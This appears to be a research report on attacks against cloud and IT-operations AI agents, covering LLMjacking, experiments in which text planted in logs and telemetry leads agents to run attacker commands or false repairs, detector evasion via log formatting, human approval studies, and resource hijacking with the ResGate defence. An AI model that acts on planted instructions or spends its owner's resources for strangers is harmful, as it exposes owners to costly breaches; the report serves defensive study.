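Both readings of the scope are defensible. The flaw was in the gateway that carried the agent's messages, and the leaked data was traffic through that gateway, which suggests that the harm was confined to it. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026) lists credentials among the exposed material, and credentials give access to other systems. An agent's messages routinely concern other systems, so the same disagreement is likely to recur with other products. CVSS 4.0, the newer version, drops the scope input and scores harm to the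 flawed system and to other systems separately.

Microsoft's record also lists the exploit code as unproven and an official fix as available. CVSS's optional adjustment for these facts multiplies 8.6 by 0.91 and 0.95, which gives 7.5 after rounding up. The match with NIST's base score is a coincidence.

For agents, the score leaves out several things, including what a particular customer allowed the agent to do. Suppose planted text could make an agent read, change and delete anything its role permits in other systems. With the same four exploitability inputs, high damage on all three properties and scope changed, the formula gives about 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10. An agent with access to an empty test account would get the same base score as one that manages a hospital's records. Customers can adjust the score for their own environment, but they first have to work out how much damage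 the agent could do.

The score also doesn't account for how often an attack on the model succeeds. Attack complexity can only be low or high, so a flaw that works in 1% of attempts may get the same value as one that works in 90%. Requiring a person to approve the agent's action would lower the score from 8.6 to 7.4, whether that person studies the request or approves it out of habit.

FIRST's specification for version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) excludes monetary losses, regulatory requirements and the number of affected customers from the score. If a flaw only let strangers start servers at the owner's expense, a scorer might record only a low loss of integrity. With scope unchanged, that gives 5.3, a medium score, however large the bill. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE-CERT, stresses that CVSS measures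 severity and is not sufficient on its own for assessing risk.

### What intruders do with stolen cloud access

Break-ins to cloud accounts provide better evidence of the harm unauthorised access causes. In the cases below, the intruders got in through stolen credentials or services left exposed to the internet, not by manipulating a victim's agent. The cases therefore help to estimate the harm done once an outsider controls an identity, but not how likely planted text is to give an outsider that control. The security companies that reported them sell protection against such attacks and tend to publish their most striking cases.

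*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion into an AWS account that the security company Sysdig observed on November 28, 2025. The intruder found valid credentials in storage buckets the victim had left public. The credentials belonged to a user without administrator rights who could read widely across the account and change the code of its functions. One of those functions ran under a role with administrator rights. The intruder replaced its code and, after three versions, obtained a new key for an administrator. This took eight minutes from the theft of the credentials, including the search for a target.

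The route resembles the role-passing problem, and a hijacked agent with the leaked user's permissions would have had the same route available.

The intruder then used 19 identities: 14 sessions under six roles, and five individual users. The intruder took over four existing users by creating new keys for them. The fifth was a new user with full administrator rights. Brucato and Clark point out that any one of the 19 would have been enough to keep access to the account.

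The intruder used the new administrator user to collect stored secrets, logs, source code, internal files and AWS's analysis of who could access what in the account. The intruder also checked that the account was not logging its use of AI models, then ran nine of them at the victim's expense.

The intruder tried five times to launch one of AWS's most powerful machines with graphics processors (GPUs), but AWS had no capacity. They then launched a less powerful type, which cost $32.77 an hour according to Sysdig, and shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. At that rate, the machine cost less than $3.

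The bill for that machine is a poor measure of how serious the intrusion was. Besides adding the new administrator, the intruder had stored a script that would have started a GPU machine with its own remote-access service. That service would have worked without AWS credentials, so revoking every key would not have closed it.

Brucato and Clark infer that the intruder was using a language model. The evidence includes the speed of the attack, a reference to a code repository that does not exist, and attempts to enter accounts with implausible numbers such as 123456789012. The intruder also looked for agents in the victim's AI service and found none in the account.

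Sysdig's researchers coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for breaking into a cloud account to use the AI models available there, with the charges billed to the account holder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers attacks on companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before the intruders lost access. Providers may waive some of these charges, so the figures are a better measure of what the intruders used than of what the victims paid.

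Thieves make money from stolen AI access by reselling it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes Jet Night, an underground service that sold unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers believe the service could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One supplier of such keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

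In several of Mandiant's cases, the victims' AI services were off until intruders turned them on with stolen keys. An account's current usage is therefore a poor guide to its exposure, because an identity allowed to enable a service can run up charges that the owner has never had to monitor.

Some intruders also created backdoor accounts to keep their access, and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. Another intruder repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around usage limits, while tracking the cost on the victim's billing page, according to a passage from Google's report in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

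One of Mandiant's cases combined nearly every kind of harm. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* summarises it from an earlier Google report, and SiliconANGLE dates the GPU theft to April 2026. The intruder entered a company's Google Cloud environment with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder then:

- set up AI software, made it publicly reachable and opened the firewall to it;
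- created a service account with the Editor role and exported its key, to be able to return;
- searched the company's data warehouse for more credentials;
- ran an AI system on the company's own data;
- requested a higher quota for GPUs and ran several large machines at the company's expense.

Except for the theft of the token, all of these steps involve provisioning or reading, which companies now give to cloud agents. An agent with enough privileges could carry out each of them. Google's data also suggests that intruders usually need control of an identity. Compromised identities played a part in 83% of the cloud compromises that Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covered for the second half of 2025.

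Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (October 2026). Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that most were searches for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed configuration files.

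One visitor sent the full instructions for an attack agent, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions defined about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into other systems, stealing databases and installing cryptocurrency-mining software, and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Had a real model been hijacked this way, its owner would have paid for the computing, and the activity would have appeared to come from the owner's service.

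The honeypot did not run any of the attacker's tools, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would have succeeded. It does show that strangers look for exposed AI services and try to use them. Symantec lists MCP servers among the targets. If a company exposed such a server with cloud tools and no sign-in, anyone who found it might be able to call those tools directly, without having to deceive a model.

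### What unauthorised machines cost before anyone notices

For rented machines, the loss is simple to estimate:

Cost = number of machines the quota allows × hourly price × hours until someone stops them

Sysdig's intruder launched a type of GPU machine with 96 virtual processors. AWS sets quotas for such machines in virtual processors, so a quota of 960 allows ten. At Sysdig's price of $32.77 an hour each, ten cost $327.70 an hour.

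| Time until someone stops them | One machine | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, as in Sysdig's case | $2.73 | $27.31 |
| 12 hours | $393 | $3,932 |
| 24 hours | $786 | $7,865 |
| 30 days | $23,594 | $235,944 |

AWS announced a price cut of about a third for this instance type in June 2025, which would bring the rate to around $22 an hour and reduce every total in proportion. The time until detection affects the cost far more, since 30 days of use costs 60 times as much as 12 hours.

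Billing alerts arrive late. According to its documentation, AWS updates the figures behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, typically eight to twelve hours apart. Its separate tool for detecting unusual spending can take up to 24 hours to flag a problem. An alert also does not stop a machine unless the customer has set up an automatic response, so the time until someone reads it adds to the delay. A company that relies on its monthly invoice may be in the last row of the table.

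The log of API calls would give a faster warning, because it records the launch itself. The owner needs a rule that flags unusual machine types, and a person or automated system that responds when it does. AWS customers can also block expensive machine types across the whole organisation, as Sysdig recommends, which limits the loss even if nobody is watching.

A quota limits the loss only if the intruder cannot raise it. The intruder in Mandiant's April case applied for more GPUs through the provider's own interface, so any estimate of an agent's blast radius should include its permission to request quota increases.

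Stolen access to AI models can cost a victim far more than unauthorised machines. Spending $100,000 in a day at Sysdig's price would take about 127 of the GPU machines, and AWS could not supply even one of the most powerful type when Sysdig's intruder asked. Stolen access to a model does not require the thief to obtain machines. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers do not limit how much text an account can process and bill for it only periodically, so victims may learn of a theft late. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Jet Night's supplier ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, which is less than the typical time between AWS's updates of its budget figures.

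## Experiments with instructions planted in logs and error reports

Researchers have begun to measure how often text planted in a log would lead an agent to do harm similar to that in break-ins with stolen keys, which the break-ins themselves do not show. They plant the text in test systems, let an agent read it and record what the agent tries to do. Of the two most relevant studies, one hides commands in cloud logs and the other plants a false diagnosis that leads to a harmful repair.

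### Commands hidden in cloud logs

For *LogJack*, Shah (2026) wrote 42 texts like those a cloud debugging agent reads: application logs, error reports, build pipeline output, API call records and function logs. Of these, 26 contain a command that would harm the cloud account, for example by widening an identity's permissions, copying data out or creating a resource. Six more contain a command that would run an outsider's code on the owner's machine (remote code execution). The other ten are controls with realistic errors and no planted command. Some controls describe an incident that engineers have already resolved, to test whether a model repeats old repairs.

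Shah stored the texts in AWS and gave eight models tools to read them. Two other tools accepted any AWS or shell command but only recorded and classified it, without running it. Each model read each text five times under each of three standing instructions. The first allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. The second added a requirement to report its findings and not execute any fixes. The third required it to execute a fix as soon as it found one. Under each instruction, each model had 160 runs on planted texts and 50 on benign ones.

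Shah counted how often a model's first dangerous command was the planted one, word for word, and how often the model issued any dangerous command at all. A set of text patterns decided what counted as dangerous, including changes to permissions, access to credentials and destructive operations. Under the first instruction, the results were:

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Any dangerous command, planted logs | Any dangerous command, benign logs | Recognised the attack |
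|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
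| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

All eight models had the same tools and texts, so the choice of model alone accounts for the range in word-for-word execution rates, from 0% to 86.2%. Sonnet's rate was 0% in 160 runs, but Shah's 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 30 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

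Phrasing also made a large difference. In all five runs with each text, GPT-4o resisted one that openly announced itself as an override but ran the command in another that cited a made-up company procedure. Devstral justified running one planted command by pointing out that the logs documented the fix. Operations logs can legitimately contain such advice, so its presence doesn't reveal an attack.

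Six of the eight models issued commands that would have run an outsider's code. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 runs each, GPT-4o in 22, Devstral in 15, Qwen3 in 8 and Kimi in 5. Neither Claude model did so under any of the three instructions. When told to execute fixes directly, five models issued such commands slightly or moderately more often, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, a drop Shah does not explain.

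Telling the model not to execute fixes worked much better than any change to the wording of the task. Seven models then ran the planted command word for word in 2% of runs or fewer, but Llama still ran it in 30.0%. On benign logs, the same instruction completely stopped Llama from running dangerous commands on its own initiative, so it was less effective against planted text, where an operator most needs it. The instruction also prevents automatic repair. An operator willing to give that up can instead remove the tools that make changes, which works for any model.

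### What the benign logs add

The benign logs help distinguish dangerous commands caused by the attack from those the model would have issued anyway. They matter most for the two Claude models, whose results go in opposite directions.

Opus issued a dangerous command in 25 of 160 runs on planted logs (15.6%) and in nine of 50 runs on benign logs (18%), so the attack does not seem to have made dangerous commands more frequent. However, about 14 of the 25 commands were the attacker's own, word for word, so the attack did change which commands Opus issued. In the other 11 runs, about 7% of the 160, Opus chose a dangerous command of its own, which it did less often than on benign logs. Perhaps it noticed the attack and became more cautious.

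The 18% rate is a problem in itself, because an operator would face it even with no attacker present. The estimate is also imprecise, because nine cases in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 31%, and because the 50 runs used only ten texts, some of which contained old repair steps that a model might repeat.

Sonnet issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 runs on logs with planted text and in none of the 50 benign runs. None of these commands matched the attacker's. Shah describes them as investigation and repair commands that the model devised itself, influenced by the planted text. An attacker could therefore provoke Sonnet into risky actions but not choose them. Whether that helps the attacker depends on the command, and the published totals do not separate harmless credential checks from damaging changes.

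Chance is an unlikely explanation for Sonnet's difference, but how unlikely depends on how similar repeated runs on the same text are. If its true rate on benign logs were also 19.4% and every run were independent, the probability of seeing none in 50 would be about 1 in 50,000. If repeated runs on one text always gave the same result, there would in effect be only ten observations, and the probability would be about 12%. Repeated runs tend to give similar results, so the actual probability is somewhere between these figures.

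Correcting for the benign rate by subtracting it from the rate under attack would give Opus about −2 points and Sonnet 19. This would make Opus look safer against attackers, although only Opus ever ran an attacker's command. Operators need both rates because they measure different things.

### Recognising an attack and resisting it

Sonnet identified the planted text as an attack in 115 of 160 runs and Opus in 128 of 160. Sonnet issued dangerous commands in 31 runs and Opus in 25. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. This is probably right, but the totals do not prove it, because every dangerous run could have been one in which the model failed to identify the attack (45 runs for Sonnet and 32 for Opus).

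A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence because the model recognized a planted text as suspicious and still followed part of it in the same run. It removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute".

A model can report an attack and still act on it, because a warning does not block the next tool call unless the developer makes the program stop. The model can also treat one part of a log as suspect and still rely on another, such as the log's description of what is broken. A company that counted how often its agent reported attacks would have recorded Gemini's run as a success.

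Models can also avoid harm without recognising an attack. Kimi recognised the attack in only 34 runs and issued dangerous commands in 68, so in at least 58 runs it did neither. In those runs it may have attributed the fault to something else, or never reached the point of proposing a repair. The owner avoids harm in such a run, but this is weak evidence that the agent would be safe if the planted text fit the fault better.

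### A false diagnosis from outside

In *LogJack*, the instructions were already in the logs when the experiment began. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), tested whether an outsider could put such instructions there. "AIOps" is the industry's name for using AI in IT operations.

The attack has four stages:

1. The outsider learns from the public side of an application what software it appears to run.
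2. The outsider deliberately causes errors, so that the application's telemetry includes text they sent. The text contains a plausible but false cause of the fault and a matching repair.
3. The errors trigger an alert, which starts the agent. Some agents run on a schedule and need no alert.
4. The agent reads the telemetry, accepts the false cause and proposes or makes the repair, which leaves a weakness that the outsider can use.

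The outside attacker does not need to know which model or agent the company uses. The planted text also does not change the agent's task, which is still to fix a fault. The researchers call the method "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a shortcut that appears to complete its task but does not, whereas here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

The researchers tested the attack in AIOpsLab, a set of realistic test applications for operations agents, using a social network, an online shop for astronomy equipment and a hotel booking service. They ran two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read telemetry and issue shell commands. The researchers tried to induce three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, downgrading a service to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting.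 They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 runs.

The attack succeeded in 90% of runs. The table adds up the per-combination results from the longer version of Pasquini and colleagues' paper, with 30 runs in each cell.

| Application | Successes with GPT-4o | Successes with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 | 28 |
| Astronomy shop | 28 | 27 |
| Hotel booking | 28 | 21 |

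The hotel service was the hardest target because visitors' words entered its telemetry only as part of web addresses, whose encoding garbles ordinary text. The garbling seems to have protected mainly the newer model, since the table shows GPT-4o following the text almost as often as it did elsewhere. In the shop, the agent had much more telemetry to read that had not been tampered with, and it was more likely to miss the planted entries.

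Recognition played a small part in the failures. Pasquini and colleagues classified 20 failed runs, and in about four of them the agent identified the text as malicious. In the rest, the text never reached the agent or had little influence on it. (The individual results imply 18 failures, not 20, a difference that the paper does not explain.)

Changing how the agent started did not stop the attack. When the agent ran on a schedule with no alert, using the most resistant combination of Flash and GPT-4.1, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs. When failed logins triggered the alert, it worked in all ten runs.

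Ten standard prompt-injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, all failed, even against the application and agent that had been easiest to attack. In 53.6% of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar contrast in security logs. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model with no tools, to label and summarise log entries that recorded attacks, and to recommend responses. Plain overrides never led it to label an attack harmless, but false claims to speak for the security team did so in 68% of cases. When the planted text claimed authority or imitated the log's structure, the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation in more than a third of cases. Planted text worked best on summaries, where imitating the log's structure succeeded in 96% of cases, usually by making the model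 omit or play down the attack.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that plain overrides would succeed 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero. A company that tests its agent only with well-known override phrases may learn very little, since even older models resist those and fall for text that resembles ordinary work.

### Filters and cleaned telemetry

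Cloud providers sell filters that look for prompt injection before text reaches a model. Shah tested four filters on the LogJack texts without letting them block anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 planted texts, Google's Model Armor detected none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected one and wrongly flagged a benign log. AWS's Bedrock filter has no comparable score because it does not inspect the results of tool calls, which is how an agent receives logs.

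The filters detected the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting. Timestamps, service names and error codes seem to make a planted command look like normal operations text. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that such bypasses are outside its reward programme, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Shah also filed a report with Microsoft.

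Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with other texts. Their false diagnoses got past Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 every time, and past DataSentinel, a research detector, 85% of the time. They say the likely reasons are that developers train these detectors mostly on ordinary prose, not telemetry, and that the detectors look for text telling the agent to abandon its task, which a false diagnosis does not do. Because the two research teams wrote their texts separately, their results together are stronger evidence of this weakness than either result alone.

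AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes anything a visitor could have written instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends harmless marker text to the application's inputs and finds which telemetry fields it appears in. A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry. When the agent requests telemetry, ordinary software uses the templates to replace visitors' text with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused a hundred errors. Engineers can still read the original entries.

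Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. The defence finds inputs with the same tool that the attack uses to reach them, so it was bound to cover nearly every field that this attack could fill. The experiment did not test the defence against an attacker who found an input that the tool had missed. The researchers argue that defenders should usually be better at finding inputs than attackers because they can read the application's source code, but they also recommend that a person check the templates. They acknowledge that the defence may miss telemetry with no regular structure.

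Removing visitors' words could also remove evidence an agent needs to diagnose a fault. To test this, the researchers gave a Flash agent 12 staged faults, three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. That loss is negligible, but the test had little power to detect a larger one because the agent failed every run of five of the 12 tasks, with or without AIOpsShield. A fault that occurs only when a visitor enters a particular name would probably be harder to diagnose if the agent saw a label instead of the name.

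AIOpsShield also protects only telemetry. It does not cover tickets or the other untrusted text that Bilal and colleagues list, such as runbooks (written repair procedures) and chat transcripts. Software cannot simply replace the customer's words in a ticket with a label, because those words are the useful part.

### Would a person catch the false repair?

Pasquini and colleagues made each false repair resemble a common fix so that it would pass an engineer's review. The agents in their experiments also added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the installed web server, although the attackers had not asked for them. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might trust the rest of the diagnosis.

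The study did not put these diagnoses in front of engineers, so the evidence on human approval comes from other tasks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke a restriction that the user had set. The share of unsafe proposals that volunteers approved fell as the screen showed more:

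- 55.0% with an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action;
- 43.3% with the exact details of the action;
- 32.5% with the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps;
- 24.2% with the same information organised around the action's overall consequence.

The difference between the last two may be due to chance. After adjustment, it was about eight percentage points in favour of the consequence summary, with an interval from 20 points in its favour to four against it. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with the full log.

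These results may overstate how much a log helps against a planted diagnosis, because the volunteers had a trusted log that the attacker could not alter. But an engineer who checks the agent's reasoning against the application's log will find the attacker's explanation there, apparently confirming it.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who did not know that security was the subject. They worked on everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated, and answered afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. When the only protection was a notice at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than others, and did slightly worse in the two programming tasks. The researchers think that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's work and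 did not question how the agent had produced it. Noticing something odd is a looser test than rejecting one proposed command, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

Habit makes approval weaker still. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and according to the website Hyrax, they stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published its figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so poor results from people helped its case.

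The same account reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a routine prompt. A repair proposed during an outage may resemble a plan. On-call engineers also have more reason than volunteers to be careful. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a tool that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines), reports that engineers check each suggested command before running it, but this finding comes from six people on one company's team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the habit of relying too much on automated advice, varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

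An engineer checking a command usually asks whether it will run and whether it might break something. A downgrade to an older version can pass both checks, and it was the false repair that worked most often on the agents, in 93% of runs. To catch it, the engineer has to ask whether anything besides text written by visitors supports the diagnosis. An approval screen could help by marking which evidence came from outside. The studies give little reason to expect that a tired engineer would stop most plausible false repairs without such help, though they can't be used to estimate a rate for trained cloud operators.

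### How far the results apply

These experiments are good evidence that planted text causes an action, because the researchers control what the agent reads, can repeat a run and can change one factor at a time, as Shah did with the instructions and Pasquini and colleagues did with the wording. They are much weaker evidence of how often attacks would succeed against real companies.

The studies mainly estimate the chance that an agent acts on planted text once the text is within its reach. Expected loss also depends on the chance that the text gets there, which varies by application. Pasquini and colleagues' tool produced about 75 tainted entries per 100 requests in the social network, 22 in the hotel service and between five and six in the shop. Loss also requires that someone attempts the attack and that the agent's permissions allow the repair.

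The rates depend on how the planted texts were written. Shah wrote the LogJack texts by hand, drawing on experience of cloud operations, and judged how well disguised each one was. A set with a larger share of crude overrides would have produced lower rates, and a set tailored to each system might have produced higher ones. Pasquini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write texts to fit each application, which may partly explain why 96% of their attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, while it ran only 52.5% of Shah's commands. The two studies also defined success differently. Shah required an exact copy of the command, while Pasquini and colleagues counted any proposed repair that matched the attacker's aim, whether or not the agent carried it out.

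Both scoring methods are inexact. Shah's patterns are unvalidated and may flag harmless commands or miss harmful ones that are worded unusually. Shah's test also stopped at the first dangerous command, so it could not record a planted command that would have come later. Pasquini and colleagues used another language model to judge success and checked 20 of its 180 verdicts by hand. They found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

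The test agents also had more freedom than many real ones. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 operations systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within set limits. AWS's DevOps Agent, whose policy excludes identity services, would probably have refused the LogJack commands that widen permissions. A coding agent with a terminal and its owner's stored credentials is much closer to the test agents. Neither experimental study attacked a commercial product, although security researchers have found a flaw of this kind in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist.

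In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, the applications had no faults of their own and the attacker caused almost every error, which is a fair model of an attack on a healthy system. During a real outage, there would also be evidence of the true cause, which might make the false diagnosis less convincing or harder to spot.

Developers have since released newer models than those in these studies. Pasquini and colleagues' comparison suggests that newer models resist better, as GPT-4.1 followed the planted repair in 84% of runs and GPT-4o in 96%. But both experiments used fixed attack texts, and a real attacker could revise a text that failed.

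## Experiments on agents that misuse resources they are allowed to use

The experiments described so far used text planted in logs. An owner's resources can also be wasted when a stranger asks an agent to use them, when a dishonest tool supplier adds unnecessary work for the agent, or when the agent chooses a riskier method than the task needs. In each case the agent uses access that its owner granted, so IAM allows the calls.

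### Doing a stranger's work

Resource hijacking means getting an agent to use its owner's computing power, quota or access for someone else's goal. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate danger from credential theft, because an agent can refuse to reveal a key and still use it for whoever asks.

To measure the danger, they built a test set called ResourceHijackBench. A language model wrote 300 scenarios with three prompts each, spread evenly over six kinds of resource:

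- computing capacity, such as GPUs, servers and storage;
- credentials and permissions;
- quotas and budgets;
- private knowledge, such as internal code and documents;
- identity and reputation, such as an official account;
- channels for communication and approval.

The agents ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Local scripts imitated the resources and recorded each use, so an agent that only claimed to have done the work did not normally count as hijacked. The experiments used fixed rules to judge most runs from these records, and GPT-5.5 to judge the rest.

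For comparison, Zeng and colleagues rewrote each attack so that the requester asked for the resource itself or for the means to control it. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Agent uses the resource for the attacker, all six kinds | Same, computing capacity only | Attacker asks for the resource itself, all six kinds | Same, computing capacity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
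| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89.6% | 81.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 76.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 82.8% | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (Google) | 70.0% | 55.3% | 7.6% | 4.0% |

Computing capacity was somewhat harder to hijack than the average resource, but attackers still succeeded in more than half of attempts on every model. Quotas and budgets, which include cloud spending, were easier to hijack, with success rates of 79.3% to 93.9%. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenClaw lowered the overall success rate from 84.1% to 72.3% and the rate for computing capacity from 76.9% to 57.1%.

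Many attacks failed for reasons that offer little protection. In about half of the failed attacks on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, the agent refused or asked for confirmation on safety grounds. In most of the others, it never used the resource and gave no safety reason. Gemini resisted the most attacks, but it raised a safety objection in only 4.8% of the failed ones. Based on these shares and the success rates, the agent objected on safety grounds to about 9% of all attacks with Qwen, 8% with DeepSeek, 5% with GPT-5.5 and 1% with Gemini. If the other attacks on Gemini failed because it was not capable enough, a more capable version could be easier to exploit.

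Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on two live agents they had set up. In a group on Lark, a workplace chat service, the attacker asked the agent to fine-tune a model (adjust it with further training). The agent did so on the GPUs available to it, though the attacker had no permission to use them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, another agent used its owner's access to a paid model to run an evaluation for a stranger, and returned the results without revealing the owner's key. Both requests looked like ordinary tasks. These are single demonstrations with no count of failed attempts, so they don't show how often the attack would work.

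### What the agents knew about the requester

Zeng and colleagues conclude that resource hijacking is a broad vulnerability in how agents use resources. That conclusion depends on what information the agents had about the person making the request. In the attacks, each agent received the attacker's prompt word for word as a single user message, with no trusted information identifying the sender. In the matching set of legitimate tasks, the test software put a trusted line naming an authenticated user before each request.

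Without other information, an agent will reasonably treat the person sending it messages as its owner, and running a training job on the owner's GPU is the kind of work the owner installed it to do. Without any defence, the agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 90.4% of the legitimate tasks and 84.1% of the attackers'. The similar rates could mean that the agent is easy to manipulate, or only that it had no reliable way to distinguish a stranger from its owner and so, like the confused deputy, could not determine whose authority it should be using.

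Some of the attacks did involve deception. Each scenario included a cover task, a harmless-looking reason for using the resource, and a model that obeyed may have believed it. The study did not test the two explanations separately, which would require sending the same request twice, once labelled as coming from the owner and once from a stranger.

The low success rate for direct requests also does not show that the models recognised outsiders, because a model may refuse to hand over a key no matter who asks. The gap of 62 to 84 percentage points does show that an owner cannot protect what a credential unlocks by relying on a model's reluctance to reveal the credential.

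The success rates are therefore best read as measuring how often an agent obeys anyone who can send it a message, though deception adds an unknown amount. They apply directly to an agent in a group chat, where people with different rights write to the same assistant, but are much less informative about an agent that takes instructions only from an authenticated engineer.

### ResGate, a check before the agent starts

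The defence that Zeng and colleagues propose, ResGate, supplies the missing identity check. It works in four steps:

1. A small model reads the request before the agent does. It reports whether the request involves a valuable resource, which of the six kinds, and what the requester wants to do with it, such as check its status, consume it or transfer it.
2. If the small model finds no valuable resource in the request, the request goes straight to the agent.
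3. Otherwise, ordinary code looks up the kind of resource, the action and the requester's identity in a fixed list of permissions. The identity comes from trusted session data, and the code ignores any claim of authority in the request.
4. The code refuses everything that the list does not permit, along with any request that the small model failed to classify.

In the tests, the list let an unidentified requester only check a resource's status, while one identified owner could do everything. Zeng and colleagues compared ResGate on OpenClaw with a safety policy written in the agent's instructions and with two existing guardrail systems for agents, AgentDoG and LlamaFirewall.

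| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, all resources | Attacks that succeeded, computing capacity | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 76.9% | 90.4% |
| AgentDoG | 83.0% | 76.0% | 85.9% |
| Written safety policy | 57.1% | 42.2% | 64.6% |
| LlamaFirewall | 55.1% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 12.7% | 89.3% |

ResGate stopped far more attacks than the other defences and blocked very little legitimate work. Under the test's rules, an attack could get past it only if the small model detected no valuable resource in the request or misclassified the action as a status check. The 23.6% of attacks that still succeeded were therefore due to the small model's errors, which let through about 28% of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence. ResGate was weakest against attacks on private knowledge, which still succeeded 58.7% of the time, down from 87.3%.

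The researchers calculated these figures without running the agent again. They applied ResGate to the 750 attacks that had succeeded without a defence and counted each one it let through as a success. Attacks that had failed the first time still counted as failures, although some might have worked on a second attempt.

A much simpler program that refused all unidentified requests would have scored better than ResGate on this benchmark. It would have stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate task, because every attacker was unidentified and every legitimate request came from the same authenticated owner. ResGate's classification is useful where an agent must serve people with partial rights, such as the members of a group chat, but the tests included no such people.

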